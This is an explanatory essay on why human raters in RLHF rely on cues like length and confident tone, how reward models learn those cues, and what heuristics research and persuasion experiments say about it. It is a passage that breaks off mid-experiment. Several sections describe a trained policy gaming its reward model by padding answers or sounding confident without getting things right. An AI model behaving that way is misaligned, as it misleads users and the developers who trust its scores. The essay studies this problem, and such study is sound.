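# When human raters rely on one cue and reward models learn it

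## From human ratings to reward models: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. AI developers adopted it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can compare two answers and choose the one they prefer. The people who choose are called raters, or annotators. They often work fast and can't check everything, so they may go by one visible feature, such as an answer's length or confident tone. A model trained on their choices may then learn that feature instead of what makes an answer good.

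Suppose a user asks whether pasta takes longer to cook high in the mountains. A short answer says that water boils at a lower temperature there, so the pasta probably needs a few more minutes. A four-paragraph answer explains air pressure correctly and without hedging, but wrongly concludes that the pasta will be done sooner because the water boils sooner. A rater who has a minute to compare them and has never cooked at high altitude picks the long answer because it looks thorough.

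The rater made a mistake on this pair, but a habit of picking the thorough-looking answer might still be reasonable if the longer answer is better in most of the pairs this rater sees.

### From one judgement to a trained model

The developer stores the judgement as a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer. Rating interfaces often collect more detail, such as a mark on a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But developers have tended to reduce those marks to a win or loss before training, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method. The record omits the rater's reason for choosing. "Chosen" means only that the rater judged the answer better than the other one on the screen, and both can be wrong.

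Many thousands of such records make up the preference data, and on these the developer trains a *reward model*. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer, so that it puts out a single number, r, for any prompt and answer. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

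The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a positive strength p and sets A's chance of beating B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the answer's score, dividing top and bottom by e^(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) - r(A))), which is the sigmoid of r(A) - r(B). Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, while the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and about 88% with a gap of 2.

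Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a loss, which for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Suppose the untrained reward model gives the short pasta answer 1.0 and the long one 0.2, but the rater chose the long one. These scores give the rater's choice a probability of 31%, so the loss is 1.17. If training reversed the two scores, the probability would rise to 69% and the loss would fall to 0.37. Training therefore raises the long answer's score and lowers the short one's.

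This procedure doesn't determine which features of the text the reward model uses to predict raters' choices. If a crude reward model could register only which answer is longer, and raters chose the longer one 60% of the time, the best-fitting score gap would be log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The longer answer would get this bonus in every pair, including the 40% where raters chose the shorter one. Real reward models pick up many features at once, so this example is heavily simplified, but it shows how a slight preference in the labels can become a constant bonus in the score.

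The last term is the *policy*, the language model that users will eventually talk to. It writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater checks these scores during training. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose method many later developers followed, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy in this way.

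The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty:

average r(answer) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the policy gives every answer the same probability as the model it started from, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that starting model. The penalty depends only on the KL, so it is the same for a given divergence whether the answers became more accurate or merely longer.

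Four methods for this stage will recur:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) samples answers, makes those that beat a learned estimate of the expected score more likely, and limits how much any one update can change the policy.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) works similarly but replaces the learned estimate with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.
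- Best-of-n leaves the policy as it is, samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

A policy trained with DPO can still learn the raters' habits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats DPO, like ordinary RLHF, as a way of inferring an objective from human feedback, and either method can pass on any regularity in the labels to the policy. A reward that a program can compute, for example by checking the answer to a mathematics problem, doesn't depend on raters. Developers now train heavily on such tasks. According to Lambert, preference training still handles style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Raters also have the least to check their judgments against when they rate these qualities.

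### Cues, and rules for using them

A *cue* is a feature that a judge can observe easily and use to infer something harder to observe. For example, a rater can see the length of an answer at a glance and might use it to guess whether the answer is correct, which may take hours to check.

Psychologists had terms for how people use cues well before anyone rated chatbots. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested how well simple rules could pick the more populous of two German cities from nine yes-or-no facts about each. One fact was whether the city had a football team in the top league. When only one city in a pair had a team, that city was larger 87% of the time. This percentage is the *cue validity*. Todd and Dieckmann, in *Heuristics for Ordering Cue Search in Decision Making*, write it as R / (R + W), the number of right decisions divided by the total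 number of right and wrong ones, counting only pairs that differ on the cue.

A cue's *discrimination rate* is how often the options differ on it, which was 30% for the football cue. Validity and discrimination rate can differ widely. Being the national capital had a validity of 100%, but with 83 cities it separates only 82 of the 3,403 possible pairs, about 2%. Someone who used only the football cue, and guessed when the cities did not differ on it, would get about 61% of all pairs right, compared with about 51% for the capital cue.

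A citation that the rater knows is fake might be an almost perfect cue but turn up only once a week. Length is less reliable, but it distinguishes the answers in nearly every pair because two answers almost never have the same number of words.

Here is the pasta pair again, with three cues and invented validities. A plus marks the answer that the cue favours.

| Cue | Validity | Short answer | Long answer |
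|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion agrees with a reference work | 0.90 | + | − |
| Longer of the two | 0.65 | − | + |
| Confident tone throughout | 0.55 | − | + |

*Take-the-best*, the rule that Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed, goes like this:

1. Look at the cue with the highest validity.
2. If the two options differ on it, choose the one it favours and stop.
3. If they don't, go to the next cue and repeat.
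4. If no cue separates the options, guess.

(The original begins with a check on whether the judge has heard of both cities. That matters when people answer from memory, and drops out when both options are on the screen.)

In the table, the reference work immediately decides the comparison in favour of the short answer, so length and tone are not considered. *Tallying* instead counts the plus signs, and the long answer wins two to one. A *weighted sum* adds up the validities, and the long answer wins again, by 1.20 to 0.90.

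The rule that uses the least information gets this pair right, but only because the example has one strong cue against two weak ones. The weighted sum gets it wrong partly because it uses validities as weights, so a cue with a validity of 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, still adds half a point. If the cues err independently of one another, the proper weight is log(v / (1 − v)), where v is the cue's validity. This weight is zero for a coin toss, and with it the short answer wins by 2.20 to 0.82.

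Now put the one-minute limit back. The rater has no time to open a reference work, so the best cue is missing for both answers and can't separate them. Take-the-best moves on to length and picks the long answer. The rater's rule hasn't changed at all; the deadline removed the cue that would have saved the judgement. From outside, this rater looks just like one who follows a *one-cue rule*, which settles every comparison on the same cue and ignores the rest. ("The longer answer is better" is the one-cue rule that matters most for preference data.)

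People probably don't follow any of these rules exactly. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose theories of choice and test them on people recruited online. The participants chose between fictitious products using expert ratings. When the ratings were yes or no, the best theory was a weighted sum in which each weight is the cue's validity raised to some power. A power of 0 makes all the weights equal, which is tallying, and a power of 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum. A large power makes the most valid cue outweigh all the others combined, which amounts to take-the-best. In the pasta table, raising the power from 1 to 2 switches the choice to the short answer.

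This flexible rule had a mean squared error of 0.038 on choices from an older experiment that wasn't used in the search, compared with 0.054 for the weighted sum, 0.076 for take-the-best and 0.078 for tallying. Participants could read each expert's accuracy on the screen, but raters of model answers have no such display, so the result doesn't show which power those raters use. It does suggest treating reliance on one cue as a matter of degree.

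### When a simple rule fits

Whether any of these rules is a good one depends on where someone uses it. *Ecological rationality* is the name for that fit between a decision rule and its environment, and the test is how well the rule does there. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe the research programme as working out in which environments a strategy succeeds or fails, and why. For the rules above, Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, give rough conditions. Take-the-best suits environments where some cues are much more valid than others and the cues overlap in what they indicate. Tallying suits those where validities are similar and the cues carry separate information. (Proofs and simulations make these conditions sharper.)

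A cue's validity depends on the collection of options it is applied to. People seem to grasp this in everyday cases. A city whose name they know is usually bigger than one they have never heard of, but Todd and Gigerenzer point out that few people apply this to Chernobyl, because they know its fame has nothing to do with its size. Similarly, a rater judging a long answer would need to know why it is long. Length is informative if the model wrote more because it had more to report, but not if it did so because an earlier round of training rewarded length, and the rater usually has no way of knowing which happened.

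The reward model's score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. A proxy is exploitable when something can raise it without improving what it stands for, and policy training systematically searches for whatever raises the score.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who discuss "length bias" in RLHF may mean any of the following:

- Raters use the cue: with everything else about an answer held fixed, changing the cue would change their choice.
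- The labels correlate with the cue: in the stored data, the answer with more of it wins more often than not.
- The reward model depends on the cue: changing it, and nothing else, changes the score.

None of these guarantees the others. Labels can favour longer answers without any rater caring about length, because the longer answers contain more of what was asked for. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) say in *A Long Way To Go* that raters may "legitimately prefer longer and more informative outputs". They trained reward models on three datasets. In one of these, the labels tended to favour longer answers even though no person had compared the answers, because a language model had been instructed to write a better and a worse one.

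The reverse can also happen. Raters may prefer long answers, but if the long answers in a dataset also contain more of the errors that raters catch, the two effects can cancel out in the totals.

A reward model can also differ from the labels it is trained on. In all three datasets, Singhal and colleagues found that the labels favoured longer answers too slightly to fully explain how strongly their reward models' scores correlated with length. If that holds generally, part of the correlation comes from training rather than from the raters. Even a strong correlation doesn't show that a reward model relies on length, though, since it might be responding to the information that longer answers tend to carry.

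The following sections therefore use different methods to test the claims. Experiments that change one feature of an answer and record people's choices provide evidence about what raters use, while counts over stored comparisons show what the labels correlate with. The cleanest evidence about the reward model comes from counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. Only training runs can show whether a policy then learns to produce the cue without the quality. All of this evidence is meant to help determine when relying on one cue is sensible and when an optimiser can exploit it.

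## Theory: when a one-cue rule is accurate and when it fails

A judge who uses only one cue loses accuracy only if the other cues would have corrected more decisions than they made wrong. Sometimes the other cues can't change any decision. In other cases they could, but the judge has too little experience to know how much weight to give them.

### When the other cues can't change the decision

In the pasta table, the reference work has a log weight of 2.20, while length and tone together have 0.82. A judge who decides by the reference work alone therefore makes the same choice as one who weighs all three.

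Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved this in general. Weights are *non-compensatory* if each one is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With such weights, the heaviest cue on which two options differ outweighs all the lighter cues combined. So take-the-best, if it checks the cues from heaviest to lightest, always agrees with the weighted sum. If the best possible weights follow this pattern, no weighted sum can be more accurate than take-the-best.

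This strong guarantee often doesn't apply. In *One-Reason Decision Making*, Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008) found non-compensatory weights in four of 20 real data sets. Adding more cues can also make the weights compensatory. For example, four cues with 65% validity each and independent errors have a combined log weight of 2.48, which exceeds that of a single cue with 90% validity.

When N objects have at most log₂ N yes-or-no cues (three cues for eight objects, for example), take-the-best is more accurate than tallying in most environments with fewer than 1,000 objects. Tallying improves when there are many more cues, because several weak cues can outweigh a strong cue that is wrong. A rater with one minute probably has few cues to work with.

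Overlap between cues also favours the simple rule. If long answers tend to have more headings, examples and citations, a rater who counts all four features may be counting length four times. Ignoring a cue that only duplicates another does not make the rater less accurate.

### How well simple rules did in simulations

For their 1996 test on German cities, Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the 83 cities and knew varying shares of the facts about them. Each simulated person judged every pair. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time, multiple regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. Multiple regression chooses the weights that best fit the data, allowing for overlap between cues, and here it could use the true populations to set those weights. Take-the-best looked up about six pieces of information per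 pair, while the other methods looked up all 20.

This was a tie, and it didn't test whether the rules could predict new cases. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran that test in 1999 on 20 problems, including house prices, professors' salaries and homelessness in American cities. They fitted each method to half of the objects and tested it on the other half. Regression fitted the first half best, but take-the-best had the highest average accuracy on the second. It used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression and tallying. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences to predict the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

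In *Reproducing Results*, Whitmore (2021) reran the city problem with 200 random splits of the data. "Minimalist" is take-the-best with the cues in random order.

| Method | Correct on the cities used for fitting | Correct on new cities |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 74.9% | 71.0% |
| Multiple regression | 75.2% | 70.8% |
| Tallying | 73.6% | 70.2% |
| Minimalist | 70.4% | 67.0% |

Take-the-best beat regression by only 0.2 points on new cities, which suggests that it did as well with much less information. Across the 20 problems, it scored at most three points below a Bayesian network, a statistical model that estimates how the cues depend on one another and that needed days of computing time.

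These results don't support using the same cue for every decision, though. Take-the-best is more accurate than the football cue alone (61%) because it moves on to another cue when the first one doesn't favor either option.

Two responses almost always differ in length, so a judge who checks length first rarely reaches a second cue, and take-the-best becomes the length rule. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, added thresholds learned from data, so that a cue decides only when the difference is large enough. This improved accuracy considerably on a data set about cars' fuel consumption and reduced it modestly on two others. A rater who ignores a difference of ten words but not one of 300 would be using such a threshold, and would need another cue when the lengths are close.

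### Why ignoring information can help

Regression uses everything that take-the-best uses and more, so it may seem odd that it didn't win easily. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this by splitting a method's prediction error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Across many samples from the same environment, a method's bias is the gap between its average answer and the truth, and its variance is how much its answer changes from one sample to the next. Noise is variation that no method can predict.

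They illustrate the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 observations, and the more flexible the curve, the better it matched its own sample. But a fairly simple degree-4 polynomial predicted new observations best, because the more flexible curves had also fitted random variation in their samples. Similarly, regression has to estimate how all the cues overlap, and with few observations it gets some of this wrong. Take-the-best doesn't estimate this overlap, so it can't make those errors.

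Take-the-best can still learn the wrong order of cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a variant that recalculates each cue's validity after accounting for the earlier cues. The variant did better in an artificial environment with non-compensatory weights and uncorrelated cues, even though those conditions should have suited take-the-best. Take-the-best did better in another environment, where every cue was as closely tied to the right answer as possible and the cues differed mainly in how often they separated two options. In both environments, variance accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two methods. Non-compensatory weights therefore don't guarantee that take-the-best will outperform other methods when it has to learn from a small sample.

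This argument applies better to raters than to reward models. A rater may read thousands of answers but rarely find out which ones were correct, so the rater has few examples from which to learn how to weigh cues. A reward model often trains on tens of thousands of comparisons. With that much data, variance is a weak explanation for its reliance on one cue, and the labels or the training are more likely causes.

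### The Bayesian reply

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that simple rules can beat regression but deny that ignoring information is what helps. Their argument starts from ridge regression, which chooses cue weights to minimise

squared error + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls all the weights towards zero. In Bayesian terms, θ is the strength of the prior belief, held before seeing the data, that no cue matters very much.

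Suppose the judge also knows in advance which way each cue points. As θ grows without limit, all the weights shrink towards zero, but Parpart and colleagues prove that their ratios approach 1. Only the ratios affect which option wins, so the limiting rule is tallying. A second model has a penalty that suppresses only the estimated overlap between cues and leaves their validities unchanged. Its limit is take-the-best when the decision rule follows the strongest single signal.

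Regression and the simple rules are then two ends of one scale, and there is no reason to expect the best setting to be at either end. Parpart and colleagues tested the range on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, and intermediate settings predicted best in every one. On the house-price data, take-the-best beat ordinary regression with 20 training cases but lost to it with 100. In the simulations where every method was given the cues' directions in advance, ordinary regression beat tallying. Regression apparently did worse earlier partly because it sometimes got a cue's direction wrong.

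A good explanation of why simple rules work is that they act like strong prior beliefs that are roughly true of many environments. A judge who gives the other cues a small weight should do better than one who ignores them, but the right weight is hard to find. The simulations show which settings worked best on the test cases, but a person judging new cases has to choose one beforehand, with limited time and memory. A simple rule may still be the best that person can manage.

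A developer with a computer has less reason to rely on a simple rule alone. *Robust priors for regularized regression*, a follow-up from 2022, describes a practical way to combine such a rule with regression. The developer first fits take-the-best or tallying, then runs a regression whose penalty pulls the weights towards that solution instead of towards zero. The regression can then depart from the simple rule where the data justify it.

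Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tries to reconcile the two camps by modelling a judge who doesn't know how reliable its own evidence is. Bogdan proves that if very large errors about reliability are likely enough, the best policy uses a finite number of the most valid cues and then stops. Under a further condition, this policy makes the same choices as take-the-best. But "best" here means minimising expected free energy, which includes an explicit penalty for committing to a view of one's own reliability. Someone who cares only about accuracy needn't accept that penalty, so the theorem doesn't refute Parpart and colleagues. Bogdan's experiment is also only indirect evidence about human raters, because it varied how long seven language models reasoned. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 points on questions chosen for their deep uncertainty.

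### When someone can change the cue

All of the evidence so far comes from environments that don't react to the judge. Cities don't acquire football teams to look more populous, for example. But the writer of an answer may make it longer or more confident because the judge rewards those qualities.

Confidence is the cue with the best-developed theory. Thomas and McFadyen proposed a model of the *confidence heuristic* in 1995, and Pulford, Colman and colleagues illustrate it with an example in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018). Two friends, Ava and Ben, are choosing between two restaurants. They want to eat together and would both enjoy the same restaurant more, but only Ava has heard anything useful about the two places. She speaks more confidently than Ben, so he defers to her, and they end up at the better restaurant even if she never gives her reasons.

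The model depends on two assumptions:

- The speaker and the listener have shared interests, so that the best outcome for one is also the best for the other.
- People express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information.

Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that under these conditions the rule reliably leads both people to the best joint decision. The rule is most useful when the evidence is hard to put into words, because tone then gives the listener information they couldn't get otherwise.

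Suppose Ava's information is right 90% of the time and Ben's 60%. If their confidence matches their accuracy, following the more confident one gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 75% for tossing a coin to decide whom to follow. If Ben consistently sounds more certain than Ava, the same rule is right only 60% of the time, even if he is sincerely overconfident rather than dishonest.

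Pulford and colleagues use a car dealer to show what happens without shared interests. The dealer may well know more than the customer about whether a used car will last another five years, but also profits from saying that it will. The customer has good reason to ignore the confident tone. (Laboratory tests have supported the heuristic in pairs of people with shared interests.)

A policy trained on ratings may not meet either assumption. Its training favours high scores, which help the reader only to the extent that they reflect what the reader needs. If a confident tone scores well whether or not the answer is correct, training will weaken any link the starting model had between tone and knowledge.

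### How much weight a fakeable cue deserves

One response is to keep using the cue but give it less weight. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, formalize this idea. They study decisions in which people know how the judge uses the data and can manipulate the data in response. The more strongly the decision depends on the data, the less informative the data become. They conclude that the judge should commit in advance to underusing the data.

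A small model with invented numbers shows why. Let quality vary between senders with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The judge estimates quality as b times the cue, so b is the weight on the cue. Senders exaggerate more when the judge relies on the cue more, and some are better at it than others:

cue = quality + b × g

Here g is a sender's skill at exaggerating, which also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and has nothing to do with quality. (If everyone exaggerated equally, the judge could simply subtract the same amount from each.) The judge's average squared error works out as

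(1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the cost of giving real differences in quality too little weight. The second is the exaggeration that gets through.

| Weight b | How the judge arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Fits it to data from before anyone exaggerated | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Keeps refitting it to current data until it settles | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Chooses it in advance to minimise the error | 0.29 |
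| 0.00 | Ignores the cue | 1.00 |

Before anyone exaggerated, the cue matched quality perfectly, so the best weight for it was 1. If the judge keeps that weight after senders start responding to it, the judge does no better than by ignoring the cue.

The best weight, 0.59, is also lower than the 0.68 the judge would reach by refitting. When the judge uses 0.59, there is less exaggeration, and refitting to the resulting data gives a weight of 0.74. A judge who switches to that weight encourages more exaggeration and eventually ends up at 0.68, with a larger error, so the judge has to commit to 0.59.

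Goodhart's law is the usual name for the general pattern in which a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Standard RLHF resembles the first row of the table because the developer fits the reward model to answers the policy wrote before it was trained against that reward, then holds the reward model fixed while the policy adapts to it. The match isn't exact, because the model above has many senders with different skills, while RLHF has one policy that gradually changes.

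### Nine raters with the same habit

Developers sometimes ask several people to rate the same pair and take the majority choice. Suppose nine raters are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least five of them are:

Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k) ≈ 0.73

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are right. The majority is right about 73% of the time, and with 99 such raters it would be right about 98% of the time.

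Now suppose all nine follow the same cue, which has a validity of 60%. They are either all right or all wrong, so the majority is right 60% of the time, and adding more raters changes nothing. Even if only four of the nine follow the cue and the other five judge independently, the majority is right only 62.5% of the time, so most of the benefit of using nine raters is lost.

Agreement between raters is a misleading measure of label quality here. Two independent raters with 60% accuracy agree on about 52% of pairs, because they are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. Two raters who follow the same cue agree on every pair. A developer who judged the labels by agreement would therefore prefer the panel that follows the cue, even though it is the worse one.

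Each rater is right 60% of the time in both cases, and using the cue may be sensible for someone who has no better information. The loss appears only when a developer combines the judgements.

Training a reward model also combines judgements. If raters' errors are independent, no feature of the text predicts them, so more data helps the model learn what makes answers better. If raters always judge by length, length predicts their labels perfectly, and more data only reinforces the wrong rule.

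A learner could in principle allow for the judge's habits. Peltola and colleagues simulated a judge who knew the true value of every option but stated preferences using take-the-best. They compared a learner that treated the judge's mistakes as random flips with one that had a built-in model of take-the-best. The Bradley-Terry formula is closer to the random-flip approach, since it treats a choice as a noisy measurement of the difference in quality and has no term for a judge who skipped most of the cues. But if the judge looked only at length, even a learner with a perfect model of the judge could not recover accuracy, because the labels contain no information about it.

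### What a small length bonus can buy

Suppose a developer trains a reward model and the learned score is

reward = content + 0.01 × (number of tokens)

where a token is a word or part of a word, and "content" stands for everything the developer actually wants. Adding 100 tokens of padding raises the reward by 1.0 and the content by nothing. That gap gives the padded answer a predicted 73% chance of beating the same answer without padding, and 300 tokens of padding would give it 95%.

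The length term may reflect a real pattern in the original data. If the reward model can detect only part of an answer's content, and longer answers in the preference data usually contained more of the content it misses, a bonus for length improves its predictions. The bonus could also improve predictions on held-out pairs from the same source. Length would then be a valid cue in the environment where the reward model learned it, but the score would still be exploitable, because padding adds length without the extra content that usually came with it in the original answers.

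The damage depends on how the developer uses the score. Suppose the developer samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward (best-of-n). Suppose also that content and length are independent and normally distributed across answers, with standard deviations of 0.5 for content and 100 tokens for length. Choosing the highest reward then raises content by about 0.4 and length by about 158 tokens on average. Choosing on content alone would raise content by about 0.9. The biased score therefore loses more than half of the possible gain, but the chosen answer is still better on average than a random one.

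Policy training can do worse, because the policy can learn to pad every answer beyond the lengths that the starting model usually produces. The KL penalty limits this padding but doesn't rule it out. With β = 0.1, adding 100 tokens still raises the objective whenever it increases the KL by less than 10. Content may also be much harder to improve than length. If the policy can gain 0.5 either by getting a difficult fact right or by adding 50 tokens, it will probably learn to add the tokens first.

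### What the evidence can test

The theory leaves five things to find out about any cue.

A cue's validity is its most basic property, and researchers need to measure it more than once because how far it falls as the policy is trained matters more than its initial value. A length rule that is right 65% of the time on answers from an untrained model may be no better than chance on answers from a policy that has learned to pad.

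The time that checking takes also matters. Suppose a one-minute glance is right 65% of the time and a nine-minute check is right 90% of the time. If nine people each glance once, their majority is right 83% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 65% when they all use the same cue. One nine-minute check takes the same total time and is more accurate in either case. For some tasks, though, no amount of time would bring a rater's accuracy to 90%, and the cue may be all the rater has.

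How well a cue works depends partly on how hard it is to fake compared with how hard it is to produce real quality. A language model can very easily pad an answer or adopt a confident tone. A calculation that the reader can follow and verify is harder to produce without getting the answer right, so it should remain informative for longer under the same pressure.

Judges need feedback to notice that a cue has stopped working. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto in which participants played bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. After 24 pairs without feedback, they started getting feedback on the correct answers. In one group, take-the-best was correct about 90% of the time, and participants' choices came to match it more often. In the other group, a weighted sum of the cues was correct about 90% of the time, and participants'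 choices matched take-the-best less often as they learned. People can evidently adjust how many cues they use, but raters who never learn which answers were correct have no basis for doing so.

Finally, researchers need to know whether raters make the same errors. To find out, they need pairs where the better answer is known independently and the cue points to the worse one. If most raters fail on the same pairs, hiring more of them won't correct the errors. Agreement rates aren't enough, since raters may agree because they are all right or because they all use the same cue.

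## Experiments on people judging other people's messages

The simulations show that take-the-best can be accurate, but not whether people use it. To find out, psychologists have mostly used tasks in which people pay for each piece of information, because the purchases show what someone looked at before choosing.

### Do people stop at one good reason?

Arndt Bröder published some of the first direct tests of take-the-best in 2000. In two of his experiments, participants played stockbrokers and predicted which of two fictional companies had the more profitable shares. They could buy up to four yes-or-no facts, such as whether each company was well established. The choices of about 65% of participants fitted take-the-best when facts were expensive, but only about 15% did when facts were cheap or free. Newell and Shanks (2003), in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, point out that this set-up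 favoured the rule, because Bröder told participants how valid each cue was and let them buy facts only in order of validity.

Newell and Shanks removed that help. In their first experiment, 16 people practised on 60 pairs of companies, seeing all four facts before each choice and the result after it. They then made 120 more predictions, buying facts at 1p each in any order they liked. Half of the participants earned 5p for each correct prediction, and the other half earned 10p. Someone who follows take-the-best stops buying as soon as a fact favours one company. The 5p group kept buying after that point 15% of the time, compared with 64% for the 10p group.

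Fewer participants used the rule than the 15% suggests. Some of these participants bought few facts because they were often guessing, and others looked up the cues in the wrong order. Newell and Shanks judged only one of the 16 to be fully consistent with take-the-best. The cues were hard to rank, though, with validities of 80%, 75%, 70% and 69%.

In the next two experiments, Newell and Shanks told people the order of the cues. Four of 12 participants then looked up facts in the right order and bought more than they needed on fewer than 20% of trials. When Newell and Shanks also removed chance from the results, so that the company with the better facts always won, 11 of 24 participants did so. (They give a figure of 75% for this last experiment, but it is a share of the 16 people who looked up the cues in the right order.)

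Some people kept buying facts even though it cost them money. Two participants in the last experiment were equally accurate, at 91.6%. One never bought more than take-the-best required and earned £3.47, while the other bought every fact on every trial and earned £0.75. In the experiment that still involved chance, some participants said they didn't trust a single fact because the company it favoured sometimes lost.

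The last experiment also included eight pairs in which the best cue favoured the wrong company. Participants first judged them on a computer, buying one fact at a time, and 11 of the 24 got all eight wrong, as take-the-best would. Newell and Shanks then showed them the same pairs on paper with all the facts given free, and only two people got all eight wrong. The average number of correct choices rose from 1.5 to 4.0.

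A rater sees both answers in full, so the rater's task is more like the one on the sheet of paper than the one on the computer. But most cues other than length still take the rater time to check. Newell and Shanks charged the same price for every fact, so their results don't show what people do when the best cue is also the most expensive.

Time pressure makes people rely more on simple rules. In two studies in *Inferences under time pressure* (2008), Rieskamp and Hoffrage compared high and low pressure, which they created either by limiting the time for each choice or by making slowness costly. A lexicographic rule, the family that includes take-the-best, best predicted people's choices under high pressure, while a weighted sum of all the cues predicted them better under low pressure. Pachur (2022) notes that people also rely more on rules of this kind when they do a second task at the same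 time. A rater who earns a fixed amount per comparison has a similar reason to hurry, since extra time on one pair delays the next payment.

### Length, and knowing little about the topic

In these tasks, the experimenter picks the cues and labels them. A written message combines its arguments with surface features such as length, so a test of length has to vary the word count while keeping the arguments the same.

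Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, studied 120 psychology students in Milwaukee. In the first session, the students gave their opinions on preserving the environment. They then listed their beliefs about the topic and relevant things they had done, with two minutes for each list. Wood and colleagues counted the items each student listed and used the totals to divide the students into three groups of about 40.

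One or two weeks later, each student read an interview in which a biology graduate student gave three arguments for not being strongly in favour of preservation. Wood and colleagues had invented the interview and written four versions, with strong or weak arguments in long or short form. The strong arguments, such as that environmental regulation increases unemployment, included factual evidence from credible sources. One weak argument was that a nuclear war would leave no future generations to appreciate nature. Long arguments averaged about 160 words each and short ones 71 to 83. The long arguments were wordier and more detailed but contained essentially the same information, and students in a pretest rated the two lengths as similarly strong.

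The students then gave their opinions again on a 15-point scale. The table shows how many points further they moved towards the interviewee's view after long arguments than after short ones, and after strong arguments than after weak ones.

| Items the student had listed | Long minus short | Strong minus weak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 7 or more | 0.1 | 1.1 |

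The average student moved by about two points in total, so 1.5 points is a large effect. Students who could recall little about the topic were more persuaded by long arguments, while those who could recall a lot were more persuaded by strong ones. (The −0.8 could easily be due to chance.)

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Wood and colleagues had planned to compare long and short messages within the low-recall group, and that difference was significant. But the interaction between length and recall, which tests whether length matters more to people who can recall less, was not significant (p < 0.17). With only 8 to 14 students for each combination of group and version, the experiment was probably too small to settle the question. The researchers also measured students' recall rather than assigning it, and in a pretest people who could recall more tended to care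 more about the topic.

Wood and colleagues also asked the students how strong, convincing, fair and carefully thought out the message was, and combined the answers into one score. This score is more relevant to raters, and length had no detectable effect on it. Even students who could recall little gave the strong arguments about 10.5 out of 15 and the weak ones about 6.4. They could evidently tell good arguments from bad ones when asked, although their opinions didn't reflect the difference.

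Rating AI answers is closer to scoring a message than to changing one's mind about the environment, so this experiment is weaker evidence of length bias in raters than its main result suggests. But students also rated the interviewee as slightly more expert when his arguments were long (p = 0.05). That impression might influence a rater who has to give one overall verdict.

In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo changed the number of arguments instead. Wood and colleagues report that people who seemed to be using simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. This tests length less directly, because nine arguments usually contain more information than three. But it may be closer to what raters see, since longer AI answers often make more points.

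People may also rely on a cue because they have little reason to think hard. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the quality of a message's arguments, the expertise of its source and how much the issue affected participants personally. Participants' attitudes depended mainly on argument quality when the issue affected them, and mainly on the source's expertise when it didn't. Raters usually have no personal stake in an answer, since someone else will use it.

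### Confidence between partners with shared interests

In 2018, Pulford and colleagues published three experiments that were the first complete test of Thomas and McFadyen's model of the confidence heuristic. In the first, 56 students worked in pairs to match a composite picture of a suspect to one of nine photographs. One partner had a good likeness and the other a poor one, and neither could see the other's picture. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed.

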